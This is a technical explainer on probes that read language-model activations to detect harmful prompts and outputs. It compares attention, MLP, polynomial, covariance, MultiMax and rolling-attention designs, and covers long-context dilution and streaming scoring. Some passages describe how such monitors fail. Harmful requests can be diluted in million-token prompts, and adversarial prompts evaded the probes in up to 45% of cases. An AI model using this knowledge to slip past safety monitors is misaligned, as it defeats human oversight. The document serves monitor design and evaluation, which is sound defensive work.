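Attention weights may help locate the harmful passage. Ilse and colleagues used them in a similar way on images. They trained with labels for whole images only, multiplied each patch by its weight, and got a heatmap that largely matched the cells experts had marked. In their examples with digits, the large weights fell on the nines, the digit the model was trained to detect.

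Their network processed each patch separately, so a patch's vector could contain only information from that patch. An activation in a language model also contains information from earlier tokens. If a head puts most of its weight on the full stop after a request for a poison, the probe can read the evidence best at the full stop, even though the evidence came from the request. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly note that the signal of a hallucination may appear before the unsupported words, because the model is already likely to produce them, or only afterwards, once the model has processed them.

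A large weight also doesn't mean that a token raised the probe's output. Token j adds its weight times its score, a_j × s_j. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.1 adds 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a score of 6 adds 0.6. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the wrong token, so it's better to plot the products.

When several tokens carry the same information, training can give a large weight to any of them, so a small weight does not show that a token is uninformative. Comparing the weights from several random initializations shows how arbitrary the choice was.

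EleutherAI measured how widely each head spreads its weight by dividing the entropy of the weights by the entropy of an even spread. This ratio is 1 for a mean probe and 0 for a head that reads a single token, and it generally rose with the number of heads. But a head can have a high ratio and still focus sharply on a few tokens. For example, a head that puts 60% of its weight on ten tokens out of 1,000 has a ratio of 0.70, because the other 40% is spread over the remaining 990.

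When it is obvious which token matters, attention probes often give it a large weight. In one of the sycophancy examples, the attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's false answer. With equal weights, each token in a reply of about a dozen would get about 0.08.

Psomas and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by replacing each head's weights in turn with an even spread and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell most for the heads that concentrated their weight on the object in the picture. A builder can run the same test on a text probe. If accuracy doesn't fall when a head's weights are made even, the head wasn't selecting anything useful. To find out whether particular words caused an alarm, the builder has to delete them from the text and run the language model again, because dropping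 only their activations leaves traces of them in the activations of every later token.

Attention weights are perhaps most useful for finding shortcuts. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's one-head probe gave large weights to words related to gender. If a probe meant to recognise occupations did this, that would be a reason to change the training data before trusting the probe's accuracy.

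## Adding a small network before pooling

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations. An MLP probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it can respond to combinations of features. The network detects different things before pooling than after it, so the builder also has to choose where to put it.

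### Combinations that a weighted sum misses

Suppose we want a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and each activation contains two features. Feature a is 1 if the statement pairs a city with its own country, and feature b is 1 if the statement contains "not". A statement is true when exactly one of the two features is 1.

| Statement | a | b | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes |
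| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |

A linear probe computes z = w_a × a + w_b × b + c. The scores of the two true statements add up to w_a + w_b + 2c, and so do the scores of the two false ones. Getting all four right would require this sum to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can do it.

A network with two hidden units can:

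h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The first unit is active for a correct pairing without "not", and the second for a wrong pairing with "not", so both true statements score +0.5 and both false ones score −0.5. Without ReLU, the two units would cancel out.

Sadeghi and Becker's linear probes worked on true and false answers, which suggests that the language model may already have combined the features itself. A small network helps only if the layer it reads still holds the features separately.

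### Before or after the average

Texts A and B have two tokens each. In text A, one token has both features and the other has neither, so the activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0). In text B, each token has a different feature, so the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both texts average to (0.5, 0.5), so any network that receives only the average must give them the same score. If we instead score each token with the network above and then average the scores, text A gets −0.5 and text B gets +0.5.

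A network before the average has a limitation of its own. Suppose the probe should flag texts in which exactly one of the features occurs anywhere, and the features never share a token. If g is the network's score for a token, the totals for the four possible texts are:

- only a: g(a) + g(neither)
- only b: g(b) + g(neither)
- both: g(a) + g(b)
- none: g(neither) + g(neither)

The first two totals add up to the same number as the last two, so the probe fails for the same reason as the linear probe. A network after the average would succeed, because the four averages differ.

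For long texts, it is probably better to put the network before the average, because averaging can dilute a rare feature so much that a network placed after it misses the feature. A network that reads one token at a time can still detect a combination of features spread across several tokens if a later token's activation also reflects the earlier features.

Papers use "MLP probe" both for a network applied before pooling and for one applied after it. Kramár and colleagues write that the network comes after pooling, but their formula applies it to each token before taking the mean. Anyone reproducing a result should check the code or the formula.

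### What the network costs

Kramár and colleagues use two layers of width 100. For activations of 4,096 numbers, these layers have 4,096 × 100 + 100 × 100 = 419,600 weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. The attention heads that follow are smaller because they read only 100 numbers per token, so ten heads need 2,000 weights instead of 81,920.

Running the network takes about 0.42 million multiplications per token. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, so the network adds about 0.005%. Training is the bigger burden because it requires storing every token's activation, as it does for an attention probe.

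*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses much larger probes, with between 46 and 86 million parameters. They read every second layer over a large part of the model, apply a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and then take a maximum. The smallest, for Qwen3-4B, is about 1% of the size of the model it monitors.

### Google DeepMind's test on public datasets

Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on the open-weights model Gemma 2 9B, using yes-or-no classification datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). They trained each design from 100 random starts per dataset. Their own linear probe trained poorly, so the table compares the median AUROC of a ten-head attention probe that includes the network to the logistic regression results from the earlier paper.

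| Dataset | Logistic regression | Attention with network |
|---|---|---|
| Short description or not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| News: technology | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News: entertainment | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Deontology | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The paper's text mentions twelve datasets, but the paper names and tabulates only nine. The text gives medians across datasets of 0.975 for the attention probe and 0.944 for logistic regression, while the table gives 0.983 and 0.951. Perhaps the text's figures cover all twelve datasets. Either way, the attention probe's median is about 0.03 higher.

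Much of the attention probe's average gain comes from one dataset, commonsense morality. The probe leads by an average of 0.028 over all nine datasets and 0.018 without that one. The training and test texts came from the same datasets, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well either probe performs on unfamiliar data.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that the network may explain the result on commonsense morality, where the earlier paper reported 0.86. But their probe differs from logistic regression in both its network and its attention heads, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require training mean-pooling and attention probes on the same data, each with and without the network.

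### The network's share of the gain

Some studies add a network and keep everything else fixed. Most find a small gain or none.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts from averaged activations, using about 69,000 examples from the WildGuardMix dataset. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP probe changed F1 by between −0.05 and +1.16 points, depending on the language model. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of how models track state in formal tasks, compared linear and MLP probes on activations at individual positions. The MLP probe was at most 0.75 points more accurate at the layers that mattered.

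*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports better results for networks. Its probes predicted which steps in a model's reasoning were important, averaging over the tokens of each step but keeping the layers separate. For most combinations of model and dataset, a network with 128 hidden units outperformed the other designs, including linear probes. Small transformers that received every token did worse than the simpler probes and took far more compute to train.

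In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), adding the network made probes worse at detecting whether an AI agent had read text containing hidden instructions. On strictly held-out data, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.972 across four layers, while the MLP probe's ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. All designs used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may have suited the linear probe better.

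These studies suggest that the network contributes little to most of the gains on the public datasets. Attention can produce large gains without a network, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev found when predicting which answers were wrong. But Oldfield and colleagues and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* applied the network after averaging, and *Refit the Probe* did no pooling. A network before pooling can detect combinations that averaging destroys, so it might do better than these studies suggest.

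### Polynomials that stop early

A probe can also combine features by multiplying them. In the example with Paris, the formula a + b − 2ab − 0.5 gives the same four scores as the network. The product ab is 1 only when both features are present, and subtracting it twice makes the score negative in that case.

Oldfield and colleagues build this idea into what they call a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with a linear probe on the average activation x̄ and adds terms of higher degree:

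z = b + w·x̄ + Σ λ_r (u_r·x̄)² + Σ λ′_r (u′_r·x̄)³ + …

Each sum runs over 64 trained directions, and the classifier goes up to degree 5. At d = 4,096, giving every pair of numbers in the activation its own weight would take about 17 million weights, and doing so for every triple would take 69 billion. With 64 directions, each degree adds only about 260,000.

The builder trains the linear probe first, freezes it, trains the degree-2 terms to improve its score, freezes those, and continues the same way with higher degrees. Each shortened version, which stops at a lower degree, is therefore a usable classifier. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all the terms together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

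In use, the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear:

1. Compute the linear score and convert it into a probability.
2. If the probability is below a chosen limit, such as 0.1, or above 0.9, stop.
3. Otherwise add the terms of the next degree and check again.

A prompt with a linear logit of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the program stops immediately. A prompt with a linear logit of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the program continues. If the degree-2 terms add 1.1 to the logit and the degree-3 terms add 1.2, the probability rises to 0.82 and then 0.94, and the program stops.

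On Gemma-3-27B, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. The exit range is centred on a probability of 0.5, but detectors with a low false positive rate often use a much higher threshold, so the builder should centre the range on that threshold instead. For example, if a detector flags only prompts with logits above 4, a prompt with a logit of 3 is a close call and should not exit early.

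*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that scores near the threshold identify the hard cases. It studies diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over many steps. A linear probe scored every step, and its F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on texts with at least one score near the threshold than on the rest. The system sends texts with many near-threshold steps to an MLP probe or an attention probe.

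The table shows the F1 scores, in per cent, of Oldfield and colleagues' probes on the WildGuardMix test set. The MLP probes have about as many weights as the polynomials.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial is ahead on every model, but its overall score is never more than 1.4 points above the linear probe's. The gap is larger on some topics. On Gemma-3-27B, the full polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe for prompts about individuals' private information and about social stereotypes.

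Oldfield and colleagues also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than a network, because the builder can compute exactly how much each pair of numbers in the activation contributed to the score. For a prompt asking for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the score was 18.11, and the two most influential pairs contributed about 0.005 each. This explanation doesn't help a person much, because the score is spread over more than 14 million pairs.

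### Averaging the products

This polynomial multiplies numbers that have already been averaged, so it can't distinguish text A from text B either. Covariance pooling instead multiplies each pair of features at every token and then averages the products, which gives 0.5 for text A and 0 for text B.

The method comes from Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, a 2026 article about models of DNA. Its example is a protein that binds to an RNA molecule only where a certain sequence lies inside an unpaired loop. A molecule with the sequence in one place and the loop in another can have the same average activation, but the protein won't bind to it.

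All pairs of 4,096 numbers would again be too many, so the probe first reduces each activation to k numbers in two ways, using trained matrices L and R. If X is the table of activations with one row per token, the pooled result is

M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / n

which has k × k entries. A linear probe then scores those entries with weights W. At k = 64 and d = 4,096, the whole probe has about 0.53 million weights, slightly more than the network of Kramár and colleagues.

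The score equals the average over tokens of x_jᵀ(LWRᵀ)x_j, a degree-2 polynomial in each activation. Covariance pooling therefore applies a simple non-linear function to each token and then mean-pools the results, so dilution affects it too.

In what it describes as small-scale experiments, Goodfire reports large gains over mean pooling on DNA. Predictions of 39 kinds of genomic measurement explained 52.9% more of the variation, and AUROC for gene functions rose by 8.4%.

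Sarfati and colleagues tried covariance pooling on a language model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about future events. Their probe, with k = 64, predicted whether each answer would turn out correct. It ranked answers about as well as the model's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758, but its probabilities were more accurate. They grouped predictions by probability and found that the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. Attention probes also ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident.

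The advantage over other probes was less consistent on two other models. On GLM-4.7-Flash, covariance pooling had the highest AUROC, 0.790, compared with 0.768 for mean pooling. On GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers selected an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783, and a linear probe gave the most accurate probabilities.

Accurate probabilities matter if someone reads them as confidence or uses them to decide when to stop computing. They don't help a detector that compares scores with a threshold, because stretching or shifting all the scores preserves their order and the builder can move the threshold to match. The forecasting result therefore supports covariance pooling in a detector less than the lower calibration error suggests.

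### Few examples and unfamiliar data

Extra capacity helps only if the training data contains the cases that need it. If the training set for the Paris probe has no statements like "Paris is not in Spain", the linear score a − b − 0.5 classifies every training example correctly, and nothing in the data favors a different rule. A network trained on that data can then fail on such statements, just as the linear probe can.

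Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, but they expect both polynomials and MLP probes to need stronger penalties to prevent overfitting on them. Kramár and colleagues, however, trained their probes for cyberattack requests on only 3,175 examples and saw little or no overfitting on their validation sets.

A large distribution shift should also favour simpler probes, because a network can learn a complicated boundary that fits only the training data. The results on hidden instructions fit this prediction, as does the MLP probe's large loss in David and colleagues' tests with many typos.

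Oldfield and colleagues found the opposite when they took probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested them on two other collections without retraining. The MLP probe in this test could also stop early.

| Test set | Probe | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 46.3 |
| ToxicChat | MLP | 82.8% | 10.1% | 53.0 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
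| OpenAI moderation data | Linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 66.3 |
| OpenAI moderation data | MLP | 89.7% | 34.5% | 67.4 |
| OpenAI moderation data | Polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 69.0 |

The polynomial probe caught more harmful texts than the linear probe on both sets and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not have done both. Some of the false alarms reflect different labelling rules. For example, ToxicChat counts a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the probes flagged it. The comparison covers only one layer of one language model, but it shows that a builder with tens of thousands of varied examples shouldn't rule out a non-linear probe just because the traffic will differ from the training data.

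## Finding a short signal in a long text

A user can paste a whole code repository into a prompt and add one harmful request. Some models accept about a million tokens, and the request may take up only ten of them. A plain average of the token scores hides such a request almost completely. A learned query helps, but less as the text grows, because softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens.

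### How softmax attention runs out of weight

In the earlier example, an attention head gives each of ten harmful tokens a query logit of 5 and a score of +4, and every other token a query logit of 0 and a score of −1. The table shows the effect of lengthening the surrounding text while the harmful passage stays the same.

| Length in tokens | Weight on the ten harmful tokens | Output | Query logit needed for a positive output |
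|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 13% | −0.35 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | −0.93 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | −0.99 | 10.1 |

The output is positive only if the harmful tokens hold more than a fifth of the weight. For a text of n tokens, this requires a query logit above ln((n − 10)/40). The required logit therefore grows by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

A probe could learn a query logit of 10.1, but doing so barely lowers the loss on short training texts. On a harmful text of 1,000 tokens, raising the logit from 7 to 10.1 moves the output from 3.59 to 3.98 and lowers the loss from 0.027 to 0.019. Yet the same increase determines whether the probe detects the harmful passage among a million tokens.

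*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the logits stay within a fixed range, every token's softmax weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. Adding heads doesn't help, since each head has the same limitation.

Language models also use softmax attention, so they can lose a short passage in the same way. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers built from language models. When they hid harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, the average detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When they instead filled the space with copies of the harmful text, it fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself. In the six models where they measured it, attention to the harmful passage from the position that produces the verdict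 fell by a factor of 3 to 5. A probe that reads only the end of a long text depends on the same kind of attention to bring the evidence there.

One remedy is to replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses such a function, called α-entmax. If k tokens share a high logit and all the others share a lower one, the k tokens keep all the weight at any text length, provided the two logits differ by at least k^(−(α−1))/(α−1). For ten harmful tokens and α = 1.5, a gap of 0.63 is enough, whereas softmax needs 10.1 at a million tokens. But one stray token in a harmless text would also take all the weight if its logit were 2 higher than the rest.

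### Taking each head's highest score

Kramár and colleagues go further and drop the weights altogether. Their MultiMax probe works as follows:

1. Pass each activation x_j through a small network to get y_j.
2. For each head h, score every token: s_hj = v_h·y_j
3. Keep only the head's highest token score: m_h = max(s_h1, …, s_hn)
4. Add the highest scores of all the heads and a constant: z = m₁ + … + m_H + b

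The heads can pick different tokens, even ones that are thousands of tokens apart.

Adding text to the end of a prompt can't lower a MultiMax score. Later tokens don't change earlier activations, so none of the maximums can fall. A user therefore can't hide a request by pasting code after it. Text placed before the request can still change the score, because it affects the activations at the request.

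The same property causes more false alarms in long texts, as with any rule that takes the highest score, and adding up the highest scores from several heads makes this worse. Suppose a head's scores on harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed. The highest of 1,000 scores will then be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Going from 1,000 harmless tokens to a million therefore raises the total of ten heads by about 16 standard deviations of a single head's scores. Real token scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the actual rise will differ.

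*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) analyses a related problem in a simplified model of attention. As a text grows, an irrelevant token becomes more likely to outcompete the relevant one. To prevent this, the relevant token's lead has to grow like the square root of the logarithm of the text's length, which is slower than the logarithmic growth in the table above but still has no upper limit.

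### Averaging within a sliding window

Kramár and colleagues also combine attention with the rolling mean, using ten heads and windows of ten tokens by default. Each head does the following:

1. Compute a query logit q·y_j and a score v·y_j for every token.
2. In each window of ten neighbouring tokens, convert the query logits into weights that add up to 1.
3. Compute the weighted average of the ten scores.
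4. Slide the window along the text and keep the highest average.

The weights in a window depend only on the tokens inside it, so a harmful token is weighted against nine others instead of a million. The published formula covers one head and doesn't specify how to combine ten. A builder can add the heads' averages in each window and then take the maximum across windows, or take each head's maximum first and then add. The first option requires the heads' evidence to be in the same window.

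The next table compares the designs, using one head and no constant. The harmful text is the same as before. Each harmless text has one stray token with a score of +4.5, and its other tokens all score −1 with a query logit of 0.

| Text | Attention | Highest token | Rolling attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 1,000 tokens | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Harmful, a million tokens | −0.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
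| Harmless, a million tokens, stray token has query logit 0 | −1.00 | 4.50 | −0.45 |
| Harmless, a million tokens, stray token has query logit 5 | −1.00 | 4.50 | 4.19 |

Rolling attention ignores the stray token only if its query logit is low. With a query logit of 5, the token gets 94% of the weight in its window and causes a false alarm. The same weighting also makes a lone harmful token with that logit stand out, which is an advantage. If the ten harmful tokens were scattered through the text, rolling attention would still give 3.71, compared with −0.5 for a plain rolling mean.

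A window of ten tokens can hold more information about intent than its length suggests, because each activation in it also reflects earlier text. That context is lost when a text is cut into pieces and each piece is classified separately, as Chen and colleagues did with six of their safety classifiers. They used pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the text, and flagged a text if the classifier flagged any piece. F1 rose from 65% to 82%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 17% to 29%. Taking the highest result over many pieces has the same drawback as taking the highest token score.

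### Google DeepMind's test on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues published the main test of these designs in January 2026. They trained probes on activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, where "short" means fewer than 10,000 tokens. They trained each design from 100 random starts, kept the run with the lowest validation error, and also used short texts to set its threshold.

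Each long harmless text was an ordinary coding request with related public code repositories added. Most of these prompts were close to the model's context limit, and their average length was over 900,000 tokens. The long attacks were built in a similar way, with the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

All the attention and MultiMax probes in the table have ten heads and a small network before pooling. The last column shows the paper's weighted test error, recalculated as explained below.

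| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Test error, as reported | Test error, with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% | 7.0% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% | 4.3% |
| Rolling attention, highest token in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% | 3.6% |
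| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% | 6.7% |

The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but almost 90% of long ones, as we would expect from dilution in a probe trained on short texts. MultiMax missed very few long attacks but raised many false alarms. The miss rates fit a set of 231 long attacks, so MultiMax missed one and rolling attention missed seven. On the 812 long harmless texts, MultiMax raised 63 false alarms and rolling attention raised ten.

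Rolling attention is also better than MultiMax with a stricter threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with a smaller penalty for missed attacks, which raised the thresholds. MultiMax then missed 3.90% of long attacks and flagged 3.33% of long harmless texts. Both rates are worse than rolling attention's in the table above, so using windows does more than trade one kind of error for the other.

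MultiMax missed 15% of short attacks but only 0.4% of long ones. The long attacks came from different requests, which may have been easier to recognise. The added code probably also raised their scores, as it did for the harmless texts, so some attacks crossed the threshold because of the code rather than the attack itself. Kramár and colleagues used one threshold for every length. A threshold that rises with length could remove some false alarms, and it would also show how many of the detections depended on the added code.

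The rule used in training also matters. When the researchers trained an ordinary attention probe and then switched to each head's highest token score, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless texts. In an attention probe, the query can give an irrelevant token almost no weight, so training doesn't have to keep that token's score low. After the switch, those weights no longer apply, and a high score on an irrelevant token can cause a false alarm. The same switch worked much better for a probe trained with rolling attention, which flagged only 1.85% of the long harmless texts. In a window where all ten tokens have low query logits, their scores still count fully, so training probably had to keep those scores low.

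Increasing the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised MultiMax's false alarm rate on long harmless texts from 8% to 82%. Rolling attention's rate stayed at about 1%.

A short window is less suited to attacks that develop over a conversation. Rolling attention missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 36% for ordinary attention and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 41 such attacks, so adding training data might help here more than another pooling rule.

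### Where the paper's text and results disagree

Kramár and colleagues write that softmax attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts" and introduce MultiMax as the remedy. But their ordinary attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless texts. Instead, it missed attacks, as the arithmetic of softmax predicts. The probe that fits their description of overtriggering was trained with attention and then switched to the highest token score.

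They also write that rolling attention with the highest token score in use outperforms all the language models, but the table gives it a test error of 2.50%, lower than Flash-Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's. The claim may come from an earlier version of the comparison. With the smaller penalty for missed attacks, the reported errors were 0.87% and 0.88% for two rolling attention probes, 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

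The reported test errors are also inconsistent with the paper's stated weight of 5 for missed attacks. The totals match the individual error rates only if that weight is 2. The last column of the table recalculates the totals from the same error rates with a weight of 5.

The correction changes some rankings. MultiMax moves slightly ahead of ordinary attention, with an error of 7.0% against 7.3%, and the exponential moving average passes the linear mean, with 8.5% against 12.3%. Rolling attention with the highest token score now beats Pro, but Flash still has the lowest error. All the rolling attention probes with ten heads remain well ahead of the ordinary attention probe trained on short texts, so the main result doesn't depend on which weight is right.

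With either weight, MultiMax is useless as an automatic block on mostly harmless traffic because it flags 7.76% of long harmless prompts. It might still be useful for choosing which prompts to send to a classifier that needs more compute.

### Training on long texts

The attention probe trained on long texts shows that softmax can work at a million tokens. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless texts, which is about as good as the best designs trained only on short texts. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of texts in test sets of 231 and 812, so the probe may have been tested on slightly different data. Small differences between its rates and those in the other rows therefore mean little.

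Training on long texts pushes the query logit higher than training on short ones does. If a logit of 7 leaves a harmful long text with a score below zero, the loss is large, and training keeps raising the logit without any new parts being added to the probe.

The drawback of training on long texts is the amount of data. At d = 4,096, the activations of one million-token text take up about 8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long-text activations in processor memory, even on large clusters, and had to move data in and out during training, which made it 22 times as expensive as training on short texts.

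That may be acceptable for one final probe, since training a probe takes much less compute than training a language model. It becomes a serious obstacle when a team wants to try hundreds of random initializations or thousands of designs. A builder whose prompts rarely exceed 10,000 tokens has a much smaller problem and can probably include full-length examples from the start.

### Searching for a design automatically

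Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score best. They started it with an ordinary attention probe, and it tried about 2,500 designs.

Early in the search, AlphaEvolve arrived at MultiMax with one addition, a learned weight for each head's maximum. The final design is more complicated:

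1. Normalise each activation and pass it through a small network.
2. Compute several features for each token, and multiply each feature by a learned gate that can shrink or enlarge it.
3. For every feature, keep both its highest and its lowest value in the text.
4. Combine these values in a weighted sum.

Keeping the lowest value lets the probe use strongly negative features as well as strongly positive ones. Training uses one penalty to push unneeded weights towards zero and another to reduce duplication among the features.

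The design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless texts. Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. In the main results, however, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which closes little more than a quarter of the gap. They attribute part of the apparent progress during the search to lucky random starts.

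This probe was trained only on short texts, but AlphaEvolve chose its design partly for its results on long ones. According to the main text, the search excluded long harmless texts, but the appendix lists a weight of 40 for false alarms on long texts and 4 for missed attacks in long texts in the score that AlphaEvolve tried to improve. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this distorted the comparison much, because the design also did well on another model and other datasets. Those were ordinary classification datasets, though, so they can't show how well the design would handle long texts not used in the search.

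The best designs perform about equally well. Kramár and colleagues estimated that if they repeated the training and selection, rolling attention would beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, the version that uses the highest token score 48% of the time, and ordinary attention more than 99.6% of the time. They chose plain rolling attention for further experiments because its results varied less between training runs than the highest-score version's. It is also simpler to build than AlphaEvolve's design, so it is the more sensible starting point for others.

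None of the designs is reliable against prompts written to evade detection. On about 17,000 adversarial prompts made with existing methods, rolling attention missed 2.4%, MultiMax 5.2% and AlphaEvolve's design 11.3%. On 431 newly generated ones, they missed 42%, 45% and 28%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% of the first set and 21% of the second.

### MultiMax on other tasks

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) independently tested MultiMax on Qwen3.5 models in *Speculative Probing*. In one experiment, they inserted personal information into half of the documents and cut every document to 2,048 tokens. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while an MLP probe that received only the average activation got 72% right. MultiMax used a middle layer and the MLP probe used the last layer, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this result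 when a short passage decides the label.

Whether MultiMax beat an MLP probe on the last token depended on the task. On Qwen3.5-9B, MultiMax was 93% accurate at detecting user requests that contradict the system prompt, compared with 80% for the last-token probe. For reasoning that repeats itself without progress, the last-token probe was slightly better, at 89.5% compared with 87.5%. Repetition can run through much of a text, and the model may already represent it at the last token.

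MultiMax also lost its advantage over the last-token probe when the data changed. On unsafe prompts from the dataset used in training, MultiMax was 80.5% accurate and the last-token probe 74.1%. On prompts from WildGuardMix, both fell to 69.0%, while Zhang and colleagues' method reached 79.0%. Their method adds a few trained vectors to the end of the text and processes them with a small extra layer that some models already use to draft several tokens ahead. Most of the training prompts were shorter than 50 tokens, so there was little dilution for MultiMax to reduce.

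MultiMax and rolling attention did not improve on ordinary attention on the short public datasets that Kramár and colleagues used with Gemma 2 9B. Both had a median AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.983 for ordinary attention. A builder who expects only short prompts can therefore keep ordinary attention, but rolling attention is the better first choice for long prompts.

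## Training on whole-text labels and scoring text as it is written

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts, which are complete before the model starts to answer. A detector can also score the answer as the model writes it, and stop the model as soon as something harmful appears. Such a detector has to produce a score at every token from only the text so far, but it is usually trained on labels for finished texts.

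### Two answers with the same beginning

Suppose two answers to the same question in the training set both begin "Household bleach is a solution of sodium hypochlorite in water." Answer A then explains how to make a poisonous gas from it and is labeled 1. Answer B then explains how to clean a bath and is labeled 0. Later words can't change earlier activations, so the activations for the first sentence are identical in both answers. Any probe therefore has to give each token of that sentence the same probability p in both.

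The simplest way to train a probe for every token is to copy the text's label to all its tokens. Each token of the shared sentence then adds

−log p − log(1 − p)

to the total loss, which is smallest at p = 0.5. The probe learns to treat a harmless sentence as a coin toss. More generally, if a share r of the training texts with a certain beginning turn out to be harmful, the best p for that beginning is r.

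This number is a forecast of how the text will end, given the training set's mix of harmful and harmless texts. With a threshold above 0.5, the sentence about bleach would not cause an alarm. But if "Sure, here are the steps" opens nine harmful answers for every harmless one in the training set, training pushes the probe's probability for that opening towards 0.9, and the probe may stop harmless instructions after a few words. A linear probe also has only one vector w, so fitting it to forecast endings from beginnings can make it worse at recognising harmful content.

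Some builders do want a forecast. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard model to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a text are, so "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score before any instructions appear. For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's AI security lab tested how well a probe can forecast. The researchers recorded the probe's score at the last token of 500 harmless beginnings, then had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group of beginnings and 43% in the highest-scoring group. The score helps predict unsafe continuations, but blocking even the highest-scoring group would have stopped more harmless continuations than harmful ones.

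Copying the label to every token is still common. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for example, trains its harmfulness and dishonesty probes this way.

### Averaging logits and weighting losses

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) makes two changes to this training method but still uses one label y per exchange.

1. Score every token with a linear probe: z_t = w·x_t + b
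2. Average the latest 16 logits: z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16
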